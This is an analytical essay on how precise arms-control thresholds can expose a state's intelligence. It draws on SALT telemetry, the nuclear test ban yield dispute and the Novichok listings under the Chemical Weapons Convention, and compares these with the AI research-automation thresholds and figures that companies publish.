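The documents partly support this. The State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* records that President Carter's senior advisers decided in July 1977 to seek a ban on every form of telemetry denial, including encryption and "encapsulation", in which the missile stores its data in a capsule instead of broadcasting it. Such a blanket ban needs no list. Stansfield Turner, the director of the CIA, reserved judgement on whether to put even this proposal to the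 Soviet Union yet. The summary does not give his reason. He may have worried that raising the subject at all would show how much the agency depended on telemetry, but he may equally have thought the timing was bad.

Other evidence fits less well. According to a press report that the CIA kept in its files, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance took a milder proposal to Moscow in October 1978, for a written understanding on which test data the parties could scramble. The Soviet side turned it down, and the report's anonymous sources claim that Turner pressed for a total ban only after that. If the sources were right, at least some American officials were ready to discuss a list, and the Soviet Union passed up a chance to learn what was on it. Soviet negotiators may have cared more about their freedom to encrypt than about learning what the Americans could intercept, or they may have thought they already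 knew most of it.

The Soviet Union held that telemetry had nothing to do with verification. On 22 December 1978, *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State* (1978) reported progress towards a joint principle against denying telemetry that verification required. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, stressed that his side's wording created an obligation. He added that the two sides could take disputes to the Standing Consultative Commission, which they had set up to handle compliance questions. But he had not yet conceded that withholding telemetry could ever impede verification.

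The next day Vance gave Gromyko an example, saying that the Soviet practice in a 29 July test with encrypted data would impede verification even under the Soviet wording. Vance reported in *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* (1978) that Gromyko "did not contradict" him. Vance was relying on silence as agreement, which is a weak basis for a treaty obligation. Carter wrote on the message that the Soviets seemed not to want an agreement at that time.

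The example was also a compromise between secrecy and precision. Vance pointed to one test without naming any particular signal. But Soviet engineers knew what they had encrypted in that test, so they could infer that the Americans needed at least some of it.

### The clause and the dispute it left

The final wording leaves each side "free to use various methods of transmitting telemetric information" in its tests, including encryption, but forbids deliberate denial of that information "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty". The clause does not specify what information verification requires or who decides.

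A member of the American delegation who opposed the treaty calls this a "Catch 22" in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*. He says the Soviets promised not to encrypt data relevant to the treaty's provisions, then kept the provisions that mattered out of the treaty. He is right that this was circular, but he overstates the problem when he calls the exercise meaningless. The final treaty limits launch-weight, throw-weight and the number of warheads a missile can release. It also treats a missile as a new type if its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differs by more than five per cent from that of an existing one. Telemetry is relevant to several of these quantities, so the treaty gave the United States grounds to object to some encryption.

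The Soviet Union could see from those same provisions which quantities the Americans cared about. The five per cent margin might even have suggested how accurately the Americans thought they could measure a missile, although governments sometimes sign margins they can't check. Neither showed which signals American stations could intercept.

The dispute reopened almost immediately. *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*, another press report in the CIA's files, describes an encrypted test of an SS-18 in December 1978, while Vance was meeting his Soviet counterparts. In *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data*, American officials say they told Moscow that they would regard such encryption as a violation once the treaty was in place. They had to send this warning separately because the clause did not settle whether it was allowed.

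A vague clause can only delay the disclosure that its drafters fear. To win an argument in the Standing Consultative Commission, the United States would have had to show that a particular act of encryption had impeded verification, which meant explaining what it could no longer monitor. Something like this happened in the 1980s. A later press report in the CIA's files quotes an official report on encrypted tests of three new Soviet missiles, the SS-24, SS-25 and SS-N-20. The official report said that the United States had no other normally available source for the data, "a fact of which we must assume the Soviets are aware". The complaint thus confirmed a gap in American intelligence, though by this account the damage was small because American officials assumed that Moscow already knew about it.

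### A number built from intelligence

An episode from the last days of SALT I gives clearer evidence that a precise proposal can reveal what its author knows. On 19 May 1972 the American delegation made a proposal that used the figure 740 for Soviet missile launchers on submarines. Smith explained in a message to Kissinger how the delegation arrived at it. The CIA estimated that the Soviet Union had 41 to 43 modern submarines in service or under construction, with 608 to 652 launchers. Another 100 launchers on older submarines brought the total to between 708 and 752.

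The delegation chose 740, in the upper part of that range, by working back from the proposed ceiling of 950. The Soviet Union could reach that ceiling by trading in 209 old land-based missiles. Subtracting those left 741, which the delegation rounded to 740.

Soviet officials knew how many launchers they had, so they could have used the proposal to judge roughly how accurate the American count was. But they would have been wrong to take 740 as the CIA's best estimate, because the exact figure came from subtraction and rounding. A rival could misread a proposed threshold for automated AI research in the same way.

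On 22 May the delegation offered a version without the number. That version would have required the Soviet Union to start retiring old launchers immediately as it built new submarines, however many it already had. Smith preferred it for its terms and did not mention secrecy, but it would also have removed the need to show an estimate. The two countries nevertheless restored the figure of 740 in the protocol they signed four days later.

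### The broader rule in START I

The United States and the Soviet Union returned to telemetry in the negotiations for START I, the strategic arms treaty they signed in July 1991. In November 1990 the White House's national security staff asked which signal parameters American intelligence agencies would specify if the treaty defined them. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, recommended in *Telemetry Signal Parameters* (1990) that, at a minimum, the Soviets keep to their current practices on transmitted power and signal parameters.

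Power mattered because a satellite cannot detect a signal that is too weak, even if it is unencrypted. In the same month the agency's *DNRO Input on START Delegation Questions on "One Watt"* (1990) discussed how hard it was to collect telemetry sent at one watt. If the United States had demanded a specific minimum wattage, Soviet engineers could have estimated how faint a signal American satellites could detect. A request to continue current practice gives no such figure. The agency's stated reason was that its satellites had to meet the treaty's verification requirements, so concealing their sensitivity may have been only a side benefit.

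START I replaced the argument over what "impedes verification" with a much broader obligation. With limited exceptions, each side had to broadcast all the telemetry from its flight tests of ICBMs and submarine-launched missiles, and could not encrypt, encapsulate or jam it. Each side also had to give the other recordings of the data, which made it less important whether a satellite could pick up a weak transmission. Neither side had to tell the other which signals it wanted.

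The obligation applied to American tests as well, and not everyone in Washington had wanted such openness. In *Note to Mr. Duckett from David S. Brandwein*, written during the SALT years, Brandwein told a CIA colleague that he was "really worried" about a possible Air Force plan to encrypt American telemetry and wanted the Air Force to reconsider. He was presumably afraid that the Soviet Union would do the same. Under START I the United States gave up most of its freedom to encrypt telemetry in return for Soviet data. A government that asked for every research log from a rival's AI laboratories, to avoid revealing which ones it needed, would have to be ready to hand over its own laboratories' logs.

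## The permitted-yield dispute in the nuclear test ban talks, 1993 to 1996

The SALT negotiators could often avoid naming a revealing number. That was harder in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty talks, because most of the nuclear powers wanted to keep setting off very small nuclear explosions and had to agree on a size limit.

The Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum in Geneva that acts only by consensus, received its mandate in 1993 and opened the talks in January 1994. According to UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business*, a history by Rebecca Johnson, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China met separately to settle what they called "activities not prohibited". The other delegations hardly discussed the scope of the ban for more than a year, because they assumed the five had to decide first.

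Every participant officially agreed to a ban with no yield threshold, meaning a limit of zero, according to Arnett's review of the first year of talks for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. (Yield is the energy an explosion releases, expressed as a weight of TNT.) But the participants had not settled whether to allow hydronuclear experiments, in which scientists set off a nuclear device in a way that releases very little nuclear energy.

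### Why they wanted small explosions

The nuclear powers said they needed small tests to maintain their existing warheads. Without full-scale testing, a country has fewer ways to find out whether an ageing warhead still works or could go off in an accident, and small explosions can supply some of that information. Critics suspected that the tests would also help develop new weapons. In a 1995 paper, Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that the tests Russia and France wanted were indisputably weapon tests, and that even yields of a few tons would be valuable to a country trying to acquire nuclear weapons.

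Britain and France first sought an exemption based on a test's purpose. They proposed that the treaty allow safety tests in "exceptional circumstances", and France suggested one every five or ten years. They argued that the United States and Russia had larger and more varied arsenals and could retire a weapon they no longer trusted, and admitted that they themselves could not. Their reasons for testing also differed, since the British talked about making a design safer and the French seemed more concerned with whether a design would work.

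No other delegation supported them. Nobody could verify that a state was using such a test for safety rather than to improve a weapon. The two governments withdrew the proposal in April 1995.

### The five positions

The five never discussed their preferred limits in open session, so most figures come from reports of private meetings. Johnson gives the following figures.

| State | Limit it reportedly wanted (TNT equivalent) | Multiple of the American figure |
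|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 kilograms (four pounds) | 1 |
| Britain | about 45 kilograms | 25 |
| Russia | 10 tons | about 5,600 |
| France | 100 to 300 tons | about 56,000 to 170,000 |
| China | officially zero; perhaps 500 tons if there had to be a limit | about 280,000 |

The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group that followed the talks, reported nearly the same figures, with 40 to 50 kilograms for Britain. Johnson ran the institute, so its report is not independent confirmation. Two of the figures do appear in a letter President Bill Clinton sent Boris Yeltsin on 11 August 1995, now among the declassified papers in the Clinton Presidential Library's *2010 0427 M Release B* (2026). Clinton reminded Yeltsin that Russia had proposed yields of up to ten tons, and referred to the American proposal of four pounds.

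On the same day, Robert Bell, Clinton's adviser on arms control, told reporters that Russia wanted "tens of tons" (White House, *Press Briefing by Special Assistant to the President for Defense Policy*, 1995). The letter is the better source, because Yeltsin's government knew what it had proposed. Cochran and Paine give a single range of 10 to 200 tons for Russia and France together, as does an ADST oral history of American diplomats (2016). That range fits Johnson's figures if Russia was at the bottom and France near the top. The Chinese figure of 500 tons is the least certain, since China refused to bargain over numbers and Johnson reports only what the others understood it to want.

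### What others could learn from the numbers

The American figure came from a safety standard. The United States considered a warhead safe if a sharp blow, such as a bullet or a fall, had less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a nuclear yield above 1.8 kilograms. American officials therefore described 1.8 kilograms as a margin of error around zero.

Other governments drew a different conclusion, inferring an American capability from the proposed number. The Acronym Institute recorded a belief that American technology was advanced enough to gain considerable design information from explosions of this size. Clinton acknowledged in his letter that some governments objected to four pounds because they thought it would give the United States a unilateral advantage, though he did not agree. These governments may have learned little that was new, since China had already warned in its first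 major statement to the conference that the more technologically advanced nuclear powers would benefit from loopholes.

China refused to name a number and instead wanted to ban any weapon test that "releases nuclear energy". The Acronym Institute attributed this to a fear that China lacked the technology for the tiny tests that the United States and Britain favoured. If that was right, China had good reason to prefer zero, which would deny its rivals a kind of test it could not use itself. But the same position appealed to the non-aligned countries, and China combined it with a demand that the treaty allow nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as developing mineral resources, so an observer could not safely conclude from the wording alone that China was behind.

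The French figure of 100 to 300 tons fits what is known about France's laboratories, which in 1994 had not yet perfected computer simulations of their weapons and so needed data from larger explosions. Johnson sees France's early insistence on acquiring simulation capabilities as a sign that it would probably resume testing before a ban took effect, unless an exemption gave it the data. In June 1995, President Jacques Chirac announced up to eight tests. Johnson made this connection in hindsight, however, so it does not show that anyone in 1994 predicted the tests from the French figure.

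Britain's negotiating positions were a poor guide to its warheads. Britain had no test site of its own and had depended on the one in Nevada since 1962, so whatever limit it proposed, it could not test without American permission. One explanation Johnson reports for its long defence of safety tests is that officials had already decided to do without them, and kept the proposal for bargaining leverage or to help France gain time. Johnson gives no technical reason for Russia's ten-ton figure.

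The most revealing explanation of a proposed yield limit came from an argument inside the American government. In June 1995 Defense Secretary William Perry publicly acknowledged that the administration was considering limits from zero to "several hundred tons". In his August briefing, Bell told a reporter why the Pentagon had wanted 500 tons. The United States was building up a programme of laboratory work and computer modelling that would replace testing in about ten years. If engineers found a fundamental defect in an important weapon before then, they might have to rebuild it, and a useful test of the rebuilt design would require a 500-ton limit. Bell thus revealed to foreign governments how long the United States thought it might need to test and roughly how large such a test would be.

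Even this number was partly political. According to Johnson, the Pentagon and others who had earlier argued for one kiloton proposed 500 tons as a compromise, and Bell hoped it would end the quarrel among the five.

### The move to zero in August 1995

Events outside the talks did the most to end the bargaining. In May 1995 the members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made it permanent and, as part of the same package, set 1996 as the deadline for a test ban. China carried out a nuclear test four days later. In June, Chirac's announcement that France would resume testing set off protests around the world and boycotts of French wine. On 27 June, at a meeting on the scope of the ban, it became clear that the non-nuclear states would no longer accept any threshold.

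The technical case for small tests was also getting weaker. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary had asked JASON, a group of senior scientists who advise the US government, to study the question. Richard Garwin, who co-wrote the report, dates it to 3 August 1995 in testimony hosted by FAS. It became public the next day during a Senate debate. The panel concluded that explosions below one kiloton would be only marginally useful for keeping the stockpile safe. That range included both four pounds and 500 tons, so the finding undercut both positions within the American government. It did not necessarily apply to France, whose laboratories had different needs.

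France was the first to announce a change. On 9 August a foreign ministry spokesman confirmed in an American radio interview that France would accept "zero", and the next day its ambassador told the conference that France envisaged a "truly comprehensive prohibition". Clinton decided that night, ending what the Los Angeles Times (1995) described as months of bickering in his administration. In *Remarks Announcing Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations*, delivered on 11 August, Clinton (1995) committed the United States to a "true zero yield" ban. Both governments backed Australia's March proposal to prohibit "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion".

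Britain accepted zero yield in September 1995. Yeltsin appeared to endorse it at a summit in October, but Russia did not formally agree until May 1996. In March 1996, China dropped its phrase about releasing nuclear energy because the other states now read the Australian wording as zero yield.

A state that asks for a yield limit of ten tons has to explain why five would not be enough, and its rivals can compare the answer with what they know about its weapons. With a limit of zero, the five nuclear powers did not have to justify any yield. Clinton recommended zero to Yeltsin as non-discriminatory and did not mention secrecy. Zero seems to have appealed mainly because no other limit could win consensus, and the protection for secrets was a side benefit.

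Governments still worried about defective warheads, but they now addressed that worry through the treaty's withdrawal clause. Clinton said he would be prepared to withdraw and test if his officials could no longer certify a critical type of weapon. Bell called this a different way of getting at the same problem as the 500-ton limit, though the withdrawal clause contains no figure. Britain attached the same conditions as the United States, France took a similar view of the clause, and Russia later issued a list that closely resembled Clinton's. A rival could learn little from any one of these statements because all four governments said much the same thing.

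The states' actions were sometimes more informative. France carried out six more tests, the last in January 1996, to prepare its laboratories to maintain the arsenal without testing. This showed that the laboratories had not been ready before.

### What counts as zero

The treaty that the UN General Assembly adopted in September 1996 does not define a nuclear explosion. The United States, Russia, Britain and France had avoided a definition from the start, to leave room for small tests. India proposed one in June 1995, based on any release of nuclear energy, but Western diplomats derided it. The draft had flaws, including a ban on some laboratory fusion research, but none of its critics accepted India's offer to rework it. The meaning of zero yield therefore depends largely on what governments said about it at the time.

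The United States carries out subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. It regards supercritical tests, which do start one, as violations of the zero standard. In 2019 it accused Russia of resuming nuclear tests. Moscow denied this categorically, and *US Department of State claims that Russia, China conducted nuclear tests* (2026), from the Russian state agency TASS, adds that the treaty's preparatory commission confirmed Russian compliance. However, the commission's monitoring system cannot rule out very small tests. The State Department repeated in April 2025 that Russia had conducted supercritical tests since 1996. But РБК's *Как США со ссылкой на Россию и КНР обосновали мощность ядерных тестов* (2026) points out that the department makes a similar claim every year without saying when, where or how the tests took place.

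The accusation against China is more specific. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for others with yields in the hundreds of tons. He also accused it of "decoupling", which means exploding a device in a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic waves. *US accuses China of secret nuclear test* (Hansler and Atwood, 2026) quotes a Chinese embassy spokesman, who said that China keeps to its testing moratorium, and Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty's monitoring organisation, who said that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the day of the alleged test. The network can detect explosions of about 500 tons or more, so it could have missed a smaller one.

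Later that month another American official, Christopher Yeaw, said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor near the Chinese test site, which he thought was very likely an explosion. Vesti.bg's *САЩ разкриват нови подробности за предполагаем таен китайски ядрен тест* (2026) reports that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, examined satellite images of the site and found no conclusive evidence for or against the charge. Yeaw also argued that the United States would face an "intolerable" disadvantage if it held to a strict zero while rivals ran tests too small to detect.

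A definition would not resolve the Chinese case, because the two governments disagree about whether an explosion happened, and a test of hundreds of tons would break the ban under any reading. A definition might help more with Russia, because the negotiators left the status of tiny supercritical experiments undefined. But Russia stated in May 1996 that it accepted a ban "without any 'thresholds'", and it denies conducting such experiments rather than defending them as permitted.

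The larger problem is that nobody can reliably verify a zero-yield limit. Clinton acknowledged in 1995 that existing systems would not detect very low-yield tests with high confidence. A 500-ton limit would roughly match what the monitoring network can now detect, although decoupling could hide tests above that limit. Limits of 1.8 or 45 kilograms would have been about as hard to verify as zero.

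Governments also cannot use the treaty's procedures for investigating a suspected test, because the treaty has never entered into force. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Коммерсантъ's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) counted 179 ratifications and reported that Moscow blames Washington for the impasse. In October 2025, President Donald Trump ordered American testing to resume "on an equal basis", and Vladimir Putin responded by asking his officials for proposals on preparing Russian tests. The United States is also trying to improve detection. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an experiment with ordinary explosives that should help the United States detect the kind of test it accuses China of hiding.

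### Why automation has no zero

Negotiators setting limits on automated AI research could not settle on zero as the test ban negotiators did. By 1995 the United States, Russia and Britain had already stopped testing, so a limit of zero mostly required them to continue as they were. AI laboratories already use AI in their research and would have to stop under such a limit. A government that wanted them to continue would have to propose a higher limit, and its rivals could then ask why it had chosen that figure.

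The test ban could also use a physical boundary, since a chain reaction either sustains itself or does not, even if outsiders cannot always tell. The share of research that AI leads grows by degrees and changes with how a laboratory counts its tasks, so it has no such boundary.

A zero limit might be possible for something much narrower, such as allowing an AI system to start a large training run without a person's approval. Even then, before proposing the ban, a government would want to check that its own laboratories were not doing this. If it refused a rival's proposal, the rival might suspect that those laboratories were already doing it or soon would be.

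## Nerve agents left off the chemical weapons lists, 1992 to 2019

Unlike the test ban negotiators, who could prohibit every nuclear explosion without a list, the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention could not prohibit every toxic chemical, because industry and medicine depend on many of them. The convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, instead bans toxic chemicals intended for use as weapons, and it lists chemicals for inspectors to watch. The ban reveals no secrets, but a government that proposes a chemical for the lists shows that it knows of the chemical and thinks it dangerous. Reluctance to reveal such knowledge may be one reason a group of Soviet nerve agents stayed off the lists for more than 25 years.

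### A ban by purpose, with lists for inspectors

Under the general-purpose criterion in Article II of the convention, a toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical weapons. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's National Authority CWC, explains that the criterion also has an objective part, which requires the type and quantity of the chemical to fit the permitted purpose. A laboratory that needs a few grams of nerve agent to test gas masks could not justify holding a tonne.

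The lists, called schedules, identify the chemicals that routine checks cover. The treaty's annex, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Schedule 1 carries the strictest duties. According to the World Trade Organization, it covers chemicals with little or no permitted use that states have developed, produced, stockpiled or used as weapons, or that otherwise pose a high risk to the treaty's purpose. Governments must declare the facilities that make these chemicals to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's agency in The Hague. They must also report each facility's planned work every year and admit inspectors.

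A government that proposes a new Schedule 1 entry therefore has to argue that somebody has made the chemical into a weapon, or that it is dangerous enough for somebody to try. Other governments will ask how the proposing government knows. It may have a source inside a foreign laboratory, or it may have made the chemical itself.

### A secret that reached the newspapers

Novichok, Russian for "newcomer", is a name for several families of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed under a secret programme called Foliant. Much of the public information about them comes from Vil Mirzayanov, an analytical chemist in the programme. In *The Skripal case*, McLeish traces the first disclosures to newspaper articles of 1991 and 1992, before any government had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention.

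Russian authorities prosecuted Mirzayanov for revealing secrets, yet they insist that Novichok does not exist, as the investigative outlet Proekt points out. The prosecution made his account more credible, since a state has little reason to charge someone with disclosing a secret he invented.

Western governments also knew of the programme by the 1990s. According to *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020), these governments did not raise the agents in the treaty negotiations because they feared that doing so would compromise their intelligence sources and methods, and that publicity might encourage others to make the agents. The original Schedule 1 therefore left them out.

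Part of what those governments wanted to protect soon leaked. In early 1997, while the United States was debating ratification, the Washington Times claimed to quote at length from a classified Pentagon publication on Russian chemical weapons. Russian officials could learn from the article that American intelligence believed the programme existed, though not necessarily how it had found out.

### Instructions to avoid the subject

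Diplomats kept avoiding discussion of the agents for years, as several leaked American cables show. Moon of Alabama's *Hillary Clinton Ordered Diplomats To Suppress 'Novichok' Discussions* (2018) is a partisan blog post, but it quotes two of the cables at length. In 2006 the chairman of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board spoke about the agents to a group of Western delegations. An American delegate then assured British, Swiss, Austrian and Czech colleagues that the United States had not developed the agents or made weapons from them. According to the American account, they all agreed that it was "a bad idea" even to discuss adding the agents to the schedules.

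In 2008 Mirzayanov published *State Secrets*, a book that included chemical structures. In March 2009, Finnish, Dutch and British specialists discussed it on the sidelines of a technical meeting in The Hague. The American delegation understood that the British defence ministry had then asked the Dutch and Finnish governments to tell their delegates not to raise it again. Later that month a Canadian delegate asked American and British colleagues whether they knew the book. The British delegate said she had heard of it but not of "novichoks", and thought it best to leave the discussion to experts at home. The American delegate claimed to be unfamiliar with the subject.

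On 3 April 2009 the U.S. State Department made similar answers official guidance. In *Australia Group* (2009), a cable to the American delegation at a meeting of countries that coordinate their export controls, the department told delegates to avoid any substantive discussion of the book, "express a lack of familiarity with the issue" and suggest leaving it to experts in national capitals. They were also to report every time somebody raised it.

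Such answers make it hard to tell informed delegates from uninformed ones, and the British delegate in The Hague may have been telling the truth. The order to report every mention suggests that Washington also hoped to learn something from the people who asked, since a delegation that brings up an obscure book on nerve agents may have colleagues at home who work on such agents. But the answers hide what delegates know only while the instruction stays secret, because anyone who has read the cable will give little weight to an American delegate's claim of ignorance.

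### Competing explanations for the silence

The April cable gives no reason for the instruction. One likely motive was to keep the agents from spreading. In Law in Action's *Assassinations and Top Secret Chemicals*, a reposted news report, Gregory Koblentz recalls that Western governments wanted to limit information about the agents for this reason, and that the United States classified them as top secret for years. Such secrecy could still matter after the book was published. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle 2022) explains that technical publications disagreed about what the agents were, and nobody could independently confirm any version. An official proposal would have revealed which version a well-informed government believed.

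Koblentz also describes a fear that listing the agents would open a "Pandora's box" by forcing governments to regulate their ingredients, which would burden the chemical industry. This motive has nothing to do with secrecy, so a rival could be wrong to take a refusal to discuss listing as proof of hidden knowledge.

The need to protect sources explains the silence in 1992 better than the silence in 2009. By 2009, Mirzayanov had moved to the United States and told his own story. Western agencies may still have had other sources whom a detailed discussion could have endangered, but no such sources appear in the cables.

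Governments may also have wanted to hide their own work on the agents. Scientists who develop detectors and treatments may need samples, and after a listing their government might have to declare the facility that makes those samples. The OPCW has since added data to its handbook and database, from which Kelle infers that the eventual listing affected some member states. This does not show which states they were, or whether they were already doing such work in 2009.

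Russia later cited other countries' knowledge of the agents to suggest that those countries could make them. A Russian paper circulated by the OPCW in April 2018 cited information about the agents in American publications and an American database. That month, a Russian defence ministry expert told the OPCW's governing council that any modern laboratory with the right equipment and staff could make them. Russia had an interest in this argument because Britain had just accused it of using one of the agents. Data on a poison are also poor evidence of a weapons programme, since a country needs such data to defend itself against the poison.

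Whatever the motives, the silence made it harder for the OPCW to establish the facts. When its Scientific Advisory Board considered the agents in 2011, it had no information to confirm the published claims scientifically. At least one government that might have supplied such information had told its diplomats not to discuss the subject.

A list of activities that trigger duties on automated AI research could create the same difficulty. Suppose a party proposed that the duties begin when a laboratory uses any of several named methods for having AI systems train their successors. If one of those methods had never been made public, the proposal would show that the party knew of it and took it seriously. The other side would then want to know whether the party had developed the method in its own laboratories or learned of it by spying on someone else's.

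### Salisbury and the rival proposals

On 4 March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, his daughter Yulia and a police officer in the English city of Salisbury. Dawn Sturgess, who later sprayed the same substance on her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle, died in July. On 12 March Prime Minister Theresa May told Parliament that the poison was a Novichok, citing "our knowledge that Russia has previously produced this agent". To make its accusation against Russia persuasive, Britain had to reveal knowledge that its officials had tried to keep out of discussions in 2009. Russia replied that it had never developed, produced or stockpiled such agents.

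In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands jointly proposed adding two Novichok families to Schedule 1. Russia submitted its own proposal, covering five groups of chemicals, on 30 November. Costanzi and Koblentz describe what each side wanted.

| Chemicals | Who proposed them | Earlier public information | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Novichok families | The joint sponsors; Russia proposed a narrower selection | Mirzayanov's book | Listed in the wider version |
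| One more Novichok agent | Russia | Mirzayanov's book | Listed |
| Two families of unrelated nerve agents | Russia | American research during the Cold War | Listed |
| A further group | Russia | Publications that gave a different account of Novichok | Withdrawn by Russia |

The joint sponsors limited what they disclosed by choosing chemicals that Mirzayanov had already described, but their choice did reveal which of the conflicting published accounts they trusted. By asking to list whole families of chemicals, they also avoided pointing to the agents they knew most about. The better-documented reason for listing families is to stop a weapons-maker from switching to a close relative of a listed chemical.

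Russia's proposal is harder to interpret. It named a Novichok agent that the joint sponsors had left out. Russian chemists may have known from their own work that the agent was dangerous, but they could also have found it in Mirzayanov's book, so Russia could propose it while denying that it had any Novichok programme. Russia also proposed unrelated nerve agents that the United States had studied but never turned into weapons, which drew attention to American research without disclosing any Russian research.

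The OPCW did not publish the details of the Russian proposal, but they became public when the US Commerce Department asked the public how the new entries might affect American companies. The details of a proposed AI threshold could become public in the same way, because governments would probably want to consult the companies it would bind.

The OPCW's Executive Council endorsed the joint proposal by consensus on 14 January 2019. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not block it. On 25 February the council voted down the Russian package, largely because the OPCW's staff had concluded that one of the five groups did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. In April Russia formally objected to the first decision and Burundi to the second, which sent both proposals to the annual conference of member states.

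Russia suggested merging the texts, but the joint sponsors refused. Russia dropped the disputed group on 24 September, and the conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November. McLeish's *Chemical arms control and disarmament* records a spontaneous round of applause. These were the first changes to the schedules since the convention took effect in 1997. The new entries describe chemicals without using the word "Novichok", so Russia could accept them without admitting to a Novichok programme.

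In early 2020 the Australia Group (2020), an export control group, agreed to add ingredients of the agents to its own list. American delegates to the group were once under orders to avoid the subject.

### What the general ban achieved without the lists

Novichok weapons were illegal throughout this period. Under the general-purpose criterion, which did not require any government to name the agents in advance, Britain could in March 2018 accuse Russia of violating the convention even though the poison was on no schedule. Britain could also accuse Russia of failing for years to declare development programmes dating from the 1970s.

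But the criterion did not bring the agents into the routine system of declarations and inspections. Before the new entries took effect in June 2020, a government could make Novichok agents for defensive research without declaring the laboratory, provided the laboratory made nothing that was then on Schedule 1. If outsiders discovered a secret weapons laboratory, its government could claim that the work was defensive research. Member states could still question one another through the treaty's formal clarification procedure, but they first had to suspect something. Britain chose not to use the procedure even after Salisbury.

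The OPCW may never recover some of the information it missed. States do not have to declare facilities that worked with the newly listed agents if they dismantled those facilities before the new rules took effect. In April 2018, a month after the British accusation, Russia announced that it would demolish the research centre where, according to former Soviet scientists, chemists had developed Novichok. Costanzi and Koblentz noted that Russia would not have to declare the centre if it finished the demolition in time.

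It is less clear that an earlier listing would have prevented the Salisbury attack. The US government, in a statement published by HSToday, predicted that adding the agents to the schedules would deter their further development and use. But a state prepared to use them for an assassination would be unlikely to declare its supply, and inspectors could easily miss the small amount it needed. There is a stronger case that an earlier listing would have led to checks on larger facilities and helped the OPCW's partner laboratories get the data they needed to identify the agents.

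The lists also remain incomplete. In August 2020, two months after the new entries took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a related nerve agent that was not on any schedule. Kelle cites the case in arguing that lists can never fully implement a general ban, and recommends that member states reaffirm the general-purpose criterion. Anyone who reads a precise list can look for a chemical just outside it. The criterion made using the agent against Navalny illegal, but laboratories had no routine duty to declare research on it.

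## The automation thresholds that AI companies publish

The leading AI companies publish a good deal about how they automate their own research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each set public thresholds at which they promise stronger safeguards, and Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to release figures on how much of their research AI does. Western officials could keep quiet about Novichok for years partly because few people outside governments knew much about it. If a rival's analysts can read all this about AI research on company websites, an American negotiator may have little left to reveal.

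### Three companies' thresholds

The companies wrote these policies for themselves and can change them. Version 3.3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 26 May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that it remained the foundation of the company's approach, but in August the company announced plans to revise it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind, reached version 3.1 on 17 April.

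| Company | Level | What would count as reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI R&D threshold | AI doubles the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| OpenAI | High | AI helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI | Critical | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months |
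| Google | Acceleration level 1 | The use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
| Google | Automation level 1 | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost |

None of these thresholds uses the indicator in the sample clause, the share of research that AI leads. They mostly measure speed against different baselines, so a laboratory could pass Anthropic's twofold test while falling well short of OpenAI's fivefold one. Google gives no multiple, but its automation level includes cost, so a system that could replace a research team at ten times the price would not reach it.

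Google openly relies on inside knowledge to judge how much AI is speeding up its own research. For other dangers, it assumes that outsiders may work harder than its testers to draw a capability out of a model. But it doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so it may use its own progress to judge how close it is to the threshold. If one of its models reached a critical level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google would aim to share information with the appropriate government authorities. It makes no similar commitment to tell the public, so a foreign government might not find out.

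### The figures from September 2026

On 17 September Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the company's Claude model led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, where AI works without people. Work counts as AI-led at level 4, where AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, meaning AI did at least large pieces of it under close direction. Claude had not reached level 5 in any area Anthropic measured.

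This is close to what the sample clause would measure, so a rival could use it to estimate when Anthropic will reach 50 per cent without joining any negotiations. If the share keeps growing by 25 points every six months, it will reach 50 per cent around February 2027. If it instead keeps multiplying as fast as it did between February and August, it would have passed 50 per cent within about five weeks of the August measurement. Two measurements aren't enough to show which projection is right, and Claude may have taken over the easiest work first.

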